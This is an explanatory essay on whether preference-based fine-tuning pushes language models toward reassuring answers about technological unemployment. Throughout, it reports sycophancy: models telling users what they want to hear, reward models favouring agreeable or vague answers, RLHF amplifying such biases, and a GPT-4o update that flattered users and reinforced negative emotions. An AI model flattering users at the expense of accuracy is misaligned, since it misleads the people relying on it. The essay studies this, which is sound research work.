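# How preference-based fine-tuning may select for reassuring answers about technological unemployment

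## The claim and the training stages it concerns

Technological unemployment is the loss of paid work to machines or software. People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about it. These assistants run on language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers train the models partly through preference-based fine-tuning, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The hypothesis is that this process favours answers that play down job losses from automation. As of December 2026, no published study seems to measure this directly, so most of the evidence for and against it comes from research on related subjects, such as flattery and forecasting.

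Take one question: "Will AI take my job as an accountant?" Here are two invented answers, which use the same two survey figures.

> Probably not. In a professional body's 2026 survey of mid-sized UK firms, 83% agreed that AI wouldn't directly mean fewer roles overall, although 68% thought it would reduce demand for some early-career accountants. The work is changing, and you can adapt. A short course in data analytics would be a good place to start.

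> It could, and sooner than you might like. In a professional body's 2026 survey of mid-sized UK firms, 68% thought AI would reduce demand for some early-career accountants, although 83% agreed it wouldn't directly mean fewer roles overall. If most of your work is routine, I'd start planning a move out of it this year.

The figures are real and come from *UK accountants still in high demand despite AI jobs shift* (2026), published by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. The sample was small, at 35 firms according to City AM's *Accountants ‘still in high demand’ despite AI impacting sector*. The first answer is a reassuring answer, meaning one that presents job loss from automation as unlikely, limited or manageable. The second is an alarming answer, which presents job loss as likely, large or hard to escape. Both terms apply whether or not the evidence supports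 the answer.

### Four things that can tilt

The most obvious difference is the stated probability, "probably not" against "it could". Neither survey figure settles which is right. The 83% is the share of firms agreeing with a statement about total roles, so a person or model has to infer the chance that one particular accountant loses their job, and that inference can be biased. *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of forecasting bias in 16 language models, included a control in which the scenario stated the base rate (how often that kind of thing happens), and every model repeated the number exactly. When the models had to infer the probability, all 16 leaned one way or the other, most of them towards optimism.

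The two answers deliberately contain the same facts in a different order. Real answers can also differ in which facts they include. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6% between 2025 and 2035. It also expects about 144,100 openings a year, all to replace workers who leave. An answer that mentioned only the openings would be accurate but would still mislead a worried clerk.

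A warm tone can be mistaken for optimism. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt reply opens with "You'll be fine". The warm reply calls the situation stressful and suggests a practice run, but makes no prediction. A rater who picked the warm reply would therefore be rewarding kindness and, if anything, penalizing the more optimistic prediction. Counting soothing words would not reveal this difference.

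The advice in an answer can also be too reassuring, even when the probability is right. An answer could put the risk at 30% and then add that there is no need to do anything yet. The advice may be the part that matters most to the accountant, and it is probably the hardest part to score.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

Training happens in stages, each starting from the model the last one produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, this stage gives a model most of its knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering.

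A bias could enter during pretraining, when the model learns from the hopes and fears people have written about automation, before anyone compares two answers. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining text are also synthetic, meaning that software generated them, so a new base model may already have the habits of earlier assistants. This makes base models a less clean baseline for measuring the effects of preference-based fine-tuning than they appear to be.

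Post-training covers everything developers then do to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees questions paired with good replies and learns to predict those replies token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly from other models. If the replies in these examples tend to reassure people who ask about their jobs, the new model will imitate them, even without any preference-based training.

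Next come the comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and developers train a reward model on the results. A reward model gives any answer a score that is meant to predict how raters would judge it. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

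Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer is equally likely to be chosen. If raters chose the reassuring answer in 60 of every 100 comparisons, its fitted score would be about 0.4 higher than the alarming answer's. The reward gap for a given question is the average of such differences, reassuring minus alarming.

The 60 raters' reasons are lost at this point. The gap is the same whether they enjoyed the reassuring answer more or thought it more accurate. Lambert points out that the chosen answer often isn't correct, only better than the alternative on the screen. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) raises the hypothesis that strain from annotation work might shift what raters reward, and that raters who share working conditions might shift together. The paper proposes auditing for this effect but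 has not yet measured it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model answers a large set of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. Optimisation pressure is how strongly this process pushes towards high scores. With the reward model fixed, RLHF adds no new view about accountants, but it can amplify an existing one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows this mathematically for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

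Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected answers, relative to the gap in the starting model. This training objective still contains an implicit reward, so the model still learns a bias present in the pairs.

A preference stage doesn't have to affect a model's opinions. The post-training in *K2-Horizon* ends with a brief preference stage that uses pairs drawn from the model's own repetitive loops to stop the looping. It's hard to see how that would make a chatbot more optimistic about jobs in accountancy. The hypothesis is about what the comparisons contain, so the presence of a preference stage is little evidence for it.

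Developers also often have a strong model choose between answers, largely because it's cheap. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more and a machine one at under a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the judging model picks the answer that better fits a written principle. Other developers use rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a particular question. Bias can come from the judging model's own tendencies and from the wording of the principles or criteria. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and machine data the reverse. If he's right, a model that slightly favors reassuring answers would do so very consistently, whereas people would at least disagree with one another.

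Much recent post-training relies on another method, in which a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem. This method probably matters less for answers about job loss. Nobody can check a ten-year employment forecast at training time, so training has to rely on somebody's judgement of the answer instead.

It is an open question which training stage most affects a model's outlook, and the closest evidence fits the hypothesis poorly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama and Qwen models on topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change across training checkpoints. The choice of example answers used in training made a large difference. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.38. Training the same model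 on Alpaca, a machine-written set of tasks, raised it by only 0.01 and moved the model towards support instead.

Preference training afterwards changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the standard datasets, where the chosen and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and so give the model little to learn from. Some shifts weren't tiny, though (support on climate change rose by 0.27 under one algorithm). When they used synthetic pairs that differed in stance, preference training could shift the models' stances.

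The effect on answers about job loss depends largely on whether the preference pairs developers actually use differ in how reassuring they are. These experiments are only a loose guide, because stances on immigration aren't forecasts and the test questions deliberately excluded purely factual ones, whereas "Will AI take my job?" is at least half a factual question.

### Why a yardstick is needed

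Researchers could test whether answers about accountants become rosier during preference training by comparing a model's checkpoints from before and after DPO. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with weights released from every major training stage, including those two. Rosier answers from the later checkpoint would show that DPO changed the answers, but not that it made them less accurate, because the earlier model might have been too gloomy.

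Judging whether an answer is biased requires an outside standard, such as labour data or expert forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of US accountants and auditors will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, so "probably not" looks like a fair reply to an American accountant who asks whether technology will take their job. The same reply to a bookkeeping clerk would be harder to defend. A model that reassures both equally therefore deserves more suspicion than one that reassures only the accountant, whose answers may reflect the evidence.

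The standards for comparison are also imperfect. A projection for an occupation isn't a probability for a person, and one that starts in 2024 predates two years of progress in AI. It can be hard to tell what effect AI has had even in the past. The Big Four accountancy firms have cut junior recruitment over the past two years, but ICAEW finds it unclear how much of that is due to AI, given offshoring and general cost-cutting in the same period. Stated probabilities are still the easiest of the four things to compare with a standard, while it isn't obvious what the standard for tone would be.

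### Five explanations

If assistants do lean towards reassuring answers about job loss, there are at least five candidate reasons.

1. Raters prefer reassurance. People who compare two answers of similar quality tend to pick the more hopeful one, the reward model learns to score hope highly, and RLHF amplifies the result.
2. Models comfort anxious users. A frightened question draws a soothing reply, while a calm economist who asked the same thing would get a cooler one.
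3. Rules discourage negative content. Labelling instructions, principles or rubrics that aim to stop a model from distressing people also mark down a frank account of job loss.
4. The pretraining text was optimistic already, and the assistant carries on in the same vein.
5. The reassuring answer is the accurate one, and the model gives it because the evidence points that way.

These explanations can all be partly true, and they overlap. Raters might prefer the hopeful answer because they have read the same optimistic articles that went into pretraining, or because the hopeful answer is right. Example answers are not listed separately because the people and models that write them may be comforting someone, following a rule or just reporting the evidence. The simplest form of the hypothesis requires rater preference to contribute substantially. Comfort and rules can influence answers through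 preference-based fine-tuning, but could equally do so through the example answers. If the cause is pretraining text or accuracy, a model trained without the preference stage would still give most of the reassuring answers.

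## The view that raters prefer reassurance and training amplifies it

According to the first of the five explanations, RLHF can turn even a slight preference for hopeful answers among raters into a strong habit in the assistant. This can happen without any rater noticing the preference or anyone at the company wanting an optimistic chatbot.

Amplification is the best-understood part of this account because it follows from the mathematics of the training objective. Researchers know much less about whether raters prefer reassurance, and they have to estimate the strength of any such preference from studies of agreement, tone and length.

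### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Shapira and colleagues start from the standard RLHF objective, which trades high scores off against drift from the starting model. Write $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. If the training finds the best possible trade-off, the new probabilities are

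$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is called a tilted policy (a "policy" in this field is a model's probabilities over answers). Training keeps the answers the starting model could already give but changes their probabilities. If one answer scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e^\beta$.

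Their first theorem follows from this formula. Let $g$ be any bounded measure of an answer, such as 1 if it has some property and 0 if it doesn't. Then the change in the average of $g$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

A property, measured by $g$, becomes more common after training exactly when it tends to occur with a high value of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's answers. Shapira and colleagues use this theorem to study agreement with a user's false belief, but the proof doesn't depend on what $g$ measures, so $g$ can also be 1 for a reassuring answer and 0 for an alarming one.

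Consider the accountant's question again, with only reassuring and alarming answers. Suppose the starting model reassures half the time, raters pick the reassuring answer in 60% of mixed pairs (one answer of each kind), and all answers of the same kind get the same score. As before, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. Only differences in score matter, so let the alarming answers score 0 and the reassuring ones 0.405.

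At $\beta = 1$, an alarming answer has a weight of 1 and a reassuring one a weight of $e^{0.405} = 1.5$, so the average weight, $Z$, is 1.25. The covariance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.5 - 1) = 0.125$, and dividing it by $Z$ gives 0.10. The reassuring share rises from 50% to 60%, the same rate at which raters chose reassuring answers. At $\beta = 5$, the reassuring weight is $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, and the trained model gives reassuring answers 88% of the time, though raters chose them only 60% of the time.

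The size of the change depends heavily on the starting share. If the model already reassured 95% of the time, the same gap would raise that to 96.6% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 5$. A researcher who compared such a model before and after RLHF would see almost no change and might conclude that raters had no preference, when the share simply had little room to rise. A rater preference should be easiest to detect on questions where the starting model is undecided.

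Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that stops the rise. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every answer with the unwanted property:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In this example, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's reassuring answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its alarming ones. Their ratio, $m_1/m_0$, is $e^{0.405\beta}$, so the penalty is 0.405 for any $\beta$. Subtracting it from the reassuring score makes the two scores equal and returns the reassuring share to 50%.

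This fix suits the original problem better than it suits job loss. Shapira and colleagues apply the penalty only where the user's belief is false, so preventing more agreement is plainly an improvement. In the accountant's case, 50% is just where the starting model happened to be, and if the evidence favors reassurance, the penalty would block an improvement. The penalty also needs a detector that can distinguish the two kinds of answer during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model optimized against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

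### When the amplification weakens or reverses

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that all answers of one kind score the same. Real answers vary in quality, and under strong optimisation pressure the best ones count for far more than the average. Shapira and colleagues give an abstract counterexample that is easy to adapt to this case. In the adapted version, every reassuring answer still scores 0.405. Of the alarming answers, 19 in 20 still score 0, but one in 20 scores 2 because it gives a believable timeline and a realistic plan for changing careers.

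Raters would still pick the reassuring answer in about 58% of mixed pairs, and the reward gap would still be positive, at about 0.3. At $\beta = 1$ the reassuring share rises from 50% to 53%. At $\beta = 5$ it drops below 1%, because the rare excellent answers make up almost all of the output.

Whether strong training pushes a model toward reassurance depends on which answers raters score highest, as well as on their average preference. For a worried accountant, the top-rated answer might be a hopeful one or a frank one with a good plan. It isn't obvious which, and a survey of average preferences wouldn't show it.

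The average can also mislead in the other direction. Shapira and colleagues prove that reassuring answers could win most comparisons and still have a lower average score if a few of them were terrible. This seems a smaller problem for the hypothesis, because training quickly makes terrible answers rare, after which the decent reassuring answers would become more common as before.

The reward model might also fail to learn the raters' preference properly. Another theorem in the paper puts a floor under the learned gap:

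$$\text{reward gap} \geq B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

$B$ is the average tilt in the raters' choices, measured in log-odds (0.405 in the example). $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting which answer wins a mixed pair, and $\delta$ limits how lopsided any pair can be. If no answer wins more than 90% of the time, so that $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. That is a demanding standard for a question that probably comes up rarely in the training comparisons. A less accurate reward model could still learn the gap, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

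Reward models can also pick up preferences that raters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 paper on such errors, compared four reward models with human judges, using pairs in which one answer had an added flaw or flourish. It reports that the models favored agreeable answers about as much as people did, but favored vague statements and jargon considerably more. "The work is changing, and you can adapt" is fairly vague. If reassuring answers are vaguer on average, reward models could score them higher even if raters didn't prefer them. Reward models also start out as pretrained language models and may inherit some of their values, which would produce a gap in reward even without a preference among raters.

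### Tests on false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested whether such reward gaps occur in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each question they generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user in 64 and correct the user in the other 64. They then scored all the answers with three public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters.

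The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and scored the corrections higher on most of the questions. The rate was similar for all three models, so the largest did not make this error less often.

The next test used best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raising $N$ increases the optimization pressure without more training. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where the gap favored agreement and less sycophantic on questions where it favored correction. Separately, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

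This is good evidence that the sign of the gap predicts the direction of the change. It is limited evidence about jobs, because all of it concerns false factual beliefs. A reward model may well have learned that muscle doesn't turn into fat and can score the correction accordingly. Nobody knows how many accountants will have work in ten years, so accuracy is likely to affect the scores less in either direction. That might make positive gaps more common on questions about job loss, though no one has checked.

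The instruction to support the user may also have produced more encouraging prose, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly have been rewarding that encouragement. This is a flaw in the experiment for their purposes, but it would count in favor of the present hypothesis, because a liking for encouragement is closer to the supposed cause than a liking for agreement.

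Agreeing with a user can be alarming rather than reassuring, as when an accountant writes "I think AI is going to take my job". A model that simply agreed with people would alarm the pessimists and reassure the optimists, so it would lean toward reassurance overall only if more users sounded hopeful than fearful. Evidence that raters reward agreement, which includes most of the research on sycophancy, therefore supports the hypothesis less than it first appears to.

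### How strong the raters' preference might be

In the best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons released by Anthropic. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected raters' choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and raters also rewarded truthfulness, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

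When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this was because sycophancy was only one of several things the model rewarded. Reassurance about jobs would similarly compete with accuracy, detail and other qualities that raters like.

A newer study separates agreement that the user deserves from agreement that they don't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, scored how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons:

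- In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judge answers as if they had asked the questions themselves, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%.
- In Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own questions, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%.
- In Community Alignment, which draws its annotators from five countries to capture diverse values, they were 15.8% and 14.3%.

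The remaining pairs were ties. Without them, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52.5% in the third. The 60% in the worked example is therefore close to the rate for agreeableness in the first two, though at the top of the range.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for more agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid factual claim. A forecast about jobs probably belongs in their category of contested factual claims, on which experts disagree or the evidence is mixed. For these claims, the more agreeable answer's margin (its wins minus its losses, as a share of all pairs) was 9.8 points in HH-RLHF, 7.8 in Chatbot Arena and 1.1 in Community Alignment.

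Higher stakes didn't have a consistent effect. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena, to 16.3 points, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Because these two largest effects move in opposite directions, they are hard to apply to losing a career, which is about as high-stakes as questions to a chatbot usually get.

Positive tone is closer to reassurance than agreement is. *Sentiment Control*, by Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, used a language model to classify the tone of answers and compared their win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. If the 64% rate held for the accountant's question, it would imply a larger gap than in the worked example.

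Arena's result may not show that raters prefer reassurance. The classifier had instructions to ignore whether the subject itself was positive or negative, so a friendly answer that predicted mass unemployment should have counted as positive. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, which Arena suggests reflects users who ask the chatbot to insult them for fun. The comparison is also observational, so better answers may simply tend to be more cheerful. Using a different dataset, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that sentiment and politeness each had only limited influence on which answer people preferred.

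The table shows what would happen if raters preferred reassurance as strongly as they preferred each of these other things. It applies the earlier calculation to the borrowed figures, starting from 50% and assuming equal scores within each group.

| What raters seemed to prefer | How often it won | Implied reward gap | Share after training at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable answers in Community Alignment (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | 52.5% | 0.10 | 62% |
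| The most influential single feature (Sharma and colleagues) | 56% | 0.24 | 77% |
| More agreeable answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | 59% | 0.36 | 86% |
| Very positive over neutral tone (Arena) | 64% | 0.58 | 95% |

The last column depends heavily on $\beta$, and 5 is only an illustration, because the real pressure depends on the developer's penalty and the scale of the reward scores. At that value, raising the preference from about 52% to about 60% turns a mild lean toward reassurance into near-uniform reassurance, and existing data can't rule out either figure.

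Evidence from training runs is mixed on how much training amplifies slight preferences. The clearest precedent is length. Chosen answers in the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF turned a similarly slight skew into a dramatic one. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), another review of the field, reports that longer answers account for much of the measured gain from preference training. But length is unusually easy to optimise for, because every comparison carries some information about it and a model can add words to any answer. Few comparisons concern job loss, so the reward model would have to generalise from a broader preference for hopeful answers.

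A direct experiment found slower growth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained pairs of small Llama models with an AI judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, the judge's rubric emphasized the value for one model and its opposite for the other. After 10 training steps, the models trained toward the values gave inappropriate agreement 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained toward the opposites. The difference was 1.66 points after 500 steps and 2.95 after 1,000.

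The steady rise matches the theory's prediction, but at 3 points it is much smaller than the 38-point jump in the worked example. Even 3 points probably overstates the effect, because the researchers picked values that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. Another 20 values, chosen at random, had effects in both directions.

### Why raters might lean towards reassurance

The most natural explanation for raters preferring reassurance is kindness. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favor the answer that feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even when the rater doesn't share the user's belief. A rater comparing two answers to a worried question, both with the same figures, might choose the gentler one without thinking much about forecasts. But this kindness would create a reward gap only to the extent that gentle answers also tend to be hopeful.

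Raters may also like practical advice that happens to be hopeful. "A short course in data analytics would be a good place to start" gives the accountant something to do and implies that the problem is manageable. Ending with a list of steps also helps, because raters and reward models both tend to give lists higher scores. If raters prefer these answers because they are useful rather than because they are reassuring, an alarming answer with an equally good plan should do just as well. That finding would be much less troubling, although the reward model might still learn to reward the hopeful tone along with the plan.

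Self-agreement, in which raters choose the answer that matches their own beliefs, is the explanation that existing data can best test. Shapira and colleagues suggest that one reason raters might reward a user's misconception is that some raters share it. For job loss, testing this explanation depends on knowing what people already believe about AI and work. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that people name job disruption as a top priority in relation to AI.

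Polls seem to count against the hypothesis. Ipsos iSay's *Is Your Boss an Algorithm?* (2026) reports that 67% of workers in the company's survey of predictions for 2026 expected AI to cause widespread job losses in their country that year. If raters held the same views and always picked the answer that matched them, the reassuring answer would win only 33% of mixed pairs, for a reward gap of about −0.71. Training at $\beta = 5$ would then cut the share of reassuring answers from 50% to about 3%.

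Other questions get more balanced replies. The Vibes' *Malaysians more confident than global peers that AI will create jobs* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 23,642 people, in which 43% thought AI might create more jobs in 2026 and 46% thought this unlikely. The two results are compatible, since AI could destroy many jobs and create many others. But they show that the prediction from self-agreement depends on which belief the answer brings to mind. It may also depend on where the raters live, since 67% in Malaysia expected AI to create more jobs and only 27% disagreed.

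People's expectations for the country can also differ from their expectations for one accountant. Ipsos iSay also reports that 71% of people expected their own future to improve, while only 49% expected the economy to. Someone can foresee widespread job losses and still assume that a qualified professional will be fine. It's hard to say which of these attitudes a rater would apply to the person asking, who is a stranger but has a specific job and problem.

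*American workers assess AI impact* (Ipsos, 2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,533 American adults, found that nearly half of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them with their work and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. Unemployed workers were more likely to think AI was already harming their line of work. A developer who hired mostly graduates with steady careers as raters might therefore record a stronger preference for reassuring answers than one who hired people between jobs, even with identical instructions. Testing this properly would require surveying the raters themselves, since national averages could be a poor guide to their beliefs.

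Raters might also resist arguments against their beliefs. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, some of whom first read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts barely changed people's views about when job losses would come. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased their worry, perhaps because it seemed more credible than a more imminent date.

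If raters react the same way, they could reject an alarming answer that gives a near date because it sounds far-fetched, whatever its evidence. This is one of the few ways self-agreement could favor reassurance despite the gloomy polls. But the survey is more than two years old, and what sounded far-fetched in early 2024 may sound fairly ordinary now.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that self-agreement has the most influence when the same person writes the question and judges the answers. The preference for agreeableness was stronger in Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions, than in Community Alignment, which loosely fits the conjecture. But the two datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it. If the conjecture is right, it would matter whether developers have answers about job loss judged by hired raters or by the worried users themselves.

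### The rater's own state

Raters' moods could also matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people under sustained strain use their own feelings as a guide to quality, and so come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and validation. In their model, if strain affects a fraction $f$ of the comparisons and changes the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by $\delta$ in those cases, the overall preference for that kind of answer shifts by $f\delta$.

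In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20% of comparisons and raises the preference for reassurance by 15 percentage points in each, which moves the overall preference from 50% to 53%. This corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12, which in the worked example would raise the reassuring share from 50% to about 65% at $\beta = 5$. These inputs are hypothetical.

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove the shift, because the shift consistently favors the same kind of answer. Shared working conditions would also make the problem harder to detect. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200 and judgments within each group were mildly correlated (0.1), they would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

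Raters' own job insecurity would be an obvious thing to study. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of low pay and precarious contracts across data work, but most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. They found little direct evidence about people who compare answers, and none of it concerns fear of losing work to AI. Such fear would be reasonable, since raters already compete with much cheaper machine judges.

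It isn't clear how raters' fear of losing their own work would affect their ratings. A rater who expects to lose the work next year might want to hear that things will be all right and choose the reassuring answer. The same rater might instead have seen tasks become scarce, find that answer glib, and prefer one that takes the threat seriously. Validation is ambiguous in the same way, because telling a frightened accountant that the fear is justified can both validate and alarm them.

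Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a prediction that could help distinguish strain from a general liking for warm answers. If strain is distorting the preferences, the effect should be strongest on questions that involve distress, crisis, loneliness or loss, and nearly absent on neutral requests for information. A general liking for warmth would affect both about equally. If strain is the cause, answers about job loss should change little for a student asking about employment trends in accountancy, and much more for an accountant who has just heard about layoffs and can't sleep.

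## The view that models comfort anxious users

An accountant who writes "AI will take my job, won't it?" expresses a pessimistic belief and worry about it. A model that agreed with the belief would give an alarming answer, while a model that soothed the worry would probably give a reassuring one. The second of the five explanations works only if models respond more to the worry than to the belief, but most research on sycophancy measures agreement with beliefs.

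### Agreement and comfort

The table gives the predictions of each habit for a worried user and for a dismissive one, who thinks the threat is overblown.

| User's message | If the model agrees with the belief | If the model comforts the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Worried: "AI will take my job, won't it?" | Alarming: "Yes, that's quite likely." | Reassuring: "Try not to worry. You'll probably be fine." |
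| Dismissive: "AI could never do my job." | Reassuring: "You're right, your work is too complex for it." | Little change, because there is no distress to soothe |

Comforting users and agreeing with them lead to opposite answers only when the user is worried. With a dismissive user, a model that tends to comfort people might still give a reassuring answer to avoid spoiling a good mood, and a model that tends to agree would give one too. Evidence that models reassure dismissive users would therefore fit either habit.

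A neutral version of the question is also necessary, because a model might reassure everybody. Suppose it gives reassuring answers to 60% of neutral questions. A rise to 75% for worried users would suggest that the model comforts them, while a fall to 45% would suggest that it agrees with them. An unchanged share could mean that the model ignores the worry or that the two tendencies cancel out.

Careful wording can partly separate a user's beliefs from their distress. "I can't sleep for worrying about AI and my job" expresses distress but no definite forecast, while "AI will replace most accountants by 2030, so how should my firm plan for it?" contains a forecast but no obvious distress. A tendency to comfort users should mainly affect answers to the first message, and a tendency to agree with them should mainly affect answers to the second.

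The best-known case of sycophancy in a released chatbot looks more like agreement than comfort. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. An accountant afraid of losing work to automation might well have received an answer that confirmed the fear.

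The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the problem, and that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, so it's hard to say how much the ratings contributed. If they did contribute, training on users' approval made the model worse at calming people down. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that even trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects.

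### Training models to be warm

The closest experiment on comfort comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer and measured how their error rates changed. The models ranged from a small Llama to GPT-4o, and all date from 2024.

The training data came from a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. The researchers sampled 1,617 of these, containing 3,667 replies, and balanced the sample across types of request. GPT-4o, instructed to keep the meaning and facts the same, then rewrote each reply in a warmer style. The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals and trained the five models on the warm replies through supervised fine-tuning.

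To check that this had worked, they used a score that compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after phrases such as "The stranger said". The trained models scored higher, and human raters also found their answers warmer.

The tests used questions with known answers. Compared with the original models, the warm models' error rates rose by:

- 8.6 percentage points on medical questions
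- 8.4 points on questions that invite common misconceptions
- 5.4 points on conspiracy theories and other disinformation
- 4.9 points on trivia

The average increase was 7.43 points. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than all of these averages, presumably because it reflects particular models and conditions.

The increase doesn't seem to be a general side effect of further training. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest lost 8.6 points on one test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 6.99 points.

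The researchers then added a personal statement to each question, such as an expression of sadness, anger or happiness. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in errors between the warm and original models widened from 7.43 points to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and when the user deferred to the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), compared the same 11.9 points with a baseline of 6.8 and described the gap as nearly doubling, while the *Nature* version reports an increase of 60%.

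The experiment shows that the warm models fell further behind the originals in accuracy when users expressed sadness, but not that their errors were hopeful. It therefore isn't good evidence that models comfort sad people at the expense of accuracy. The sad statements accompanied questions about trivia, medicine or popular myths, and a wrong answer to a trivia question doesn't comfort anyone. Testing for hopeful errors would take questions with both a hopeful wrong answer and a gloomy one, such as questions about a patient's chance of recovery.

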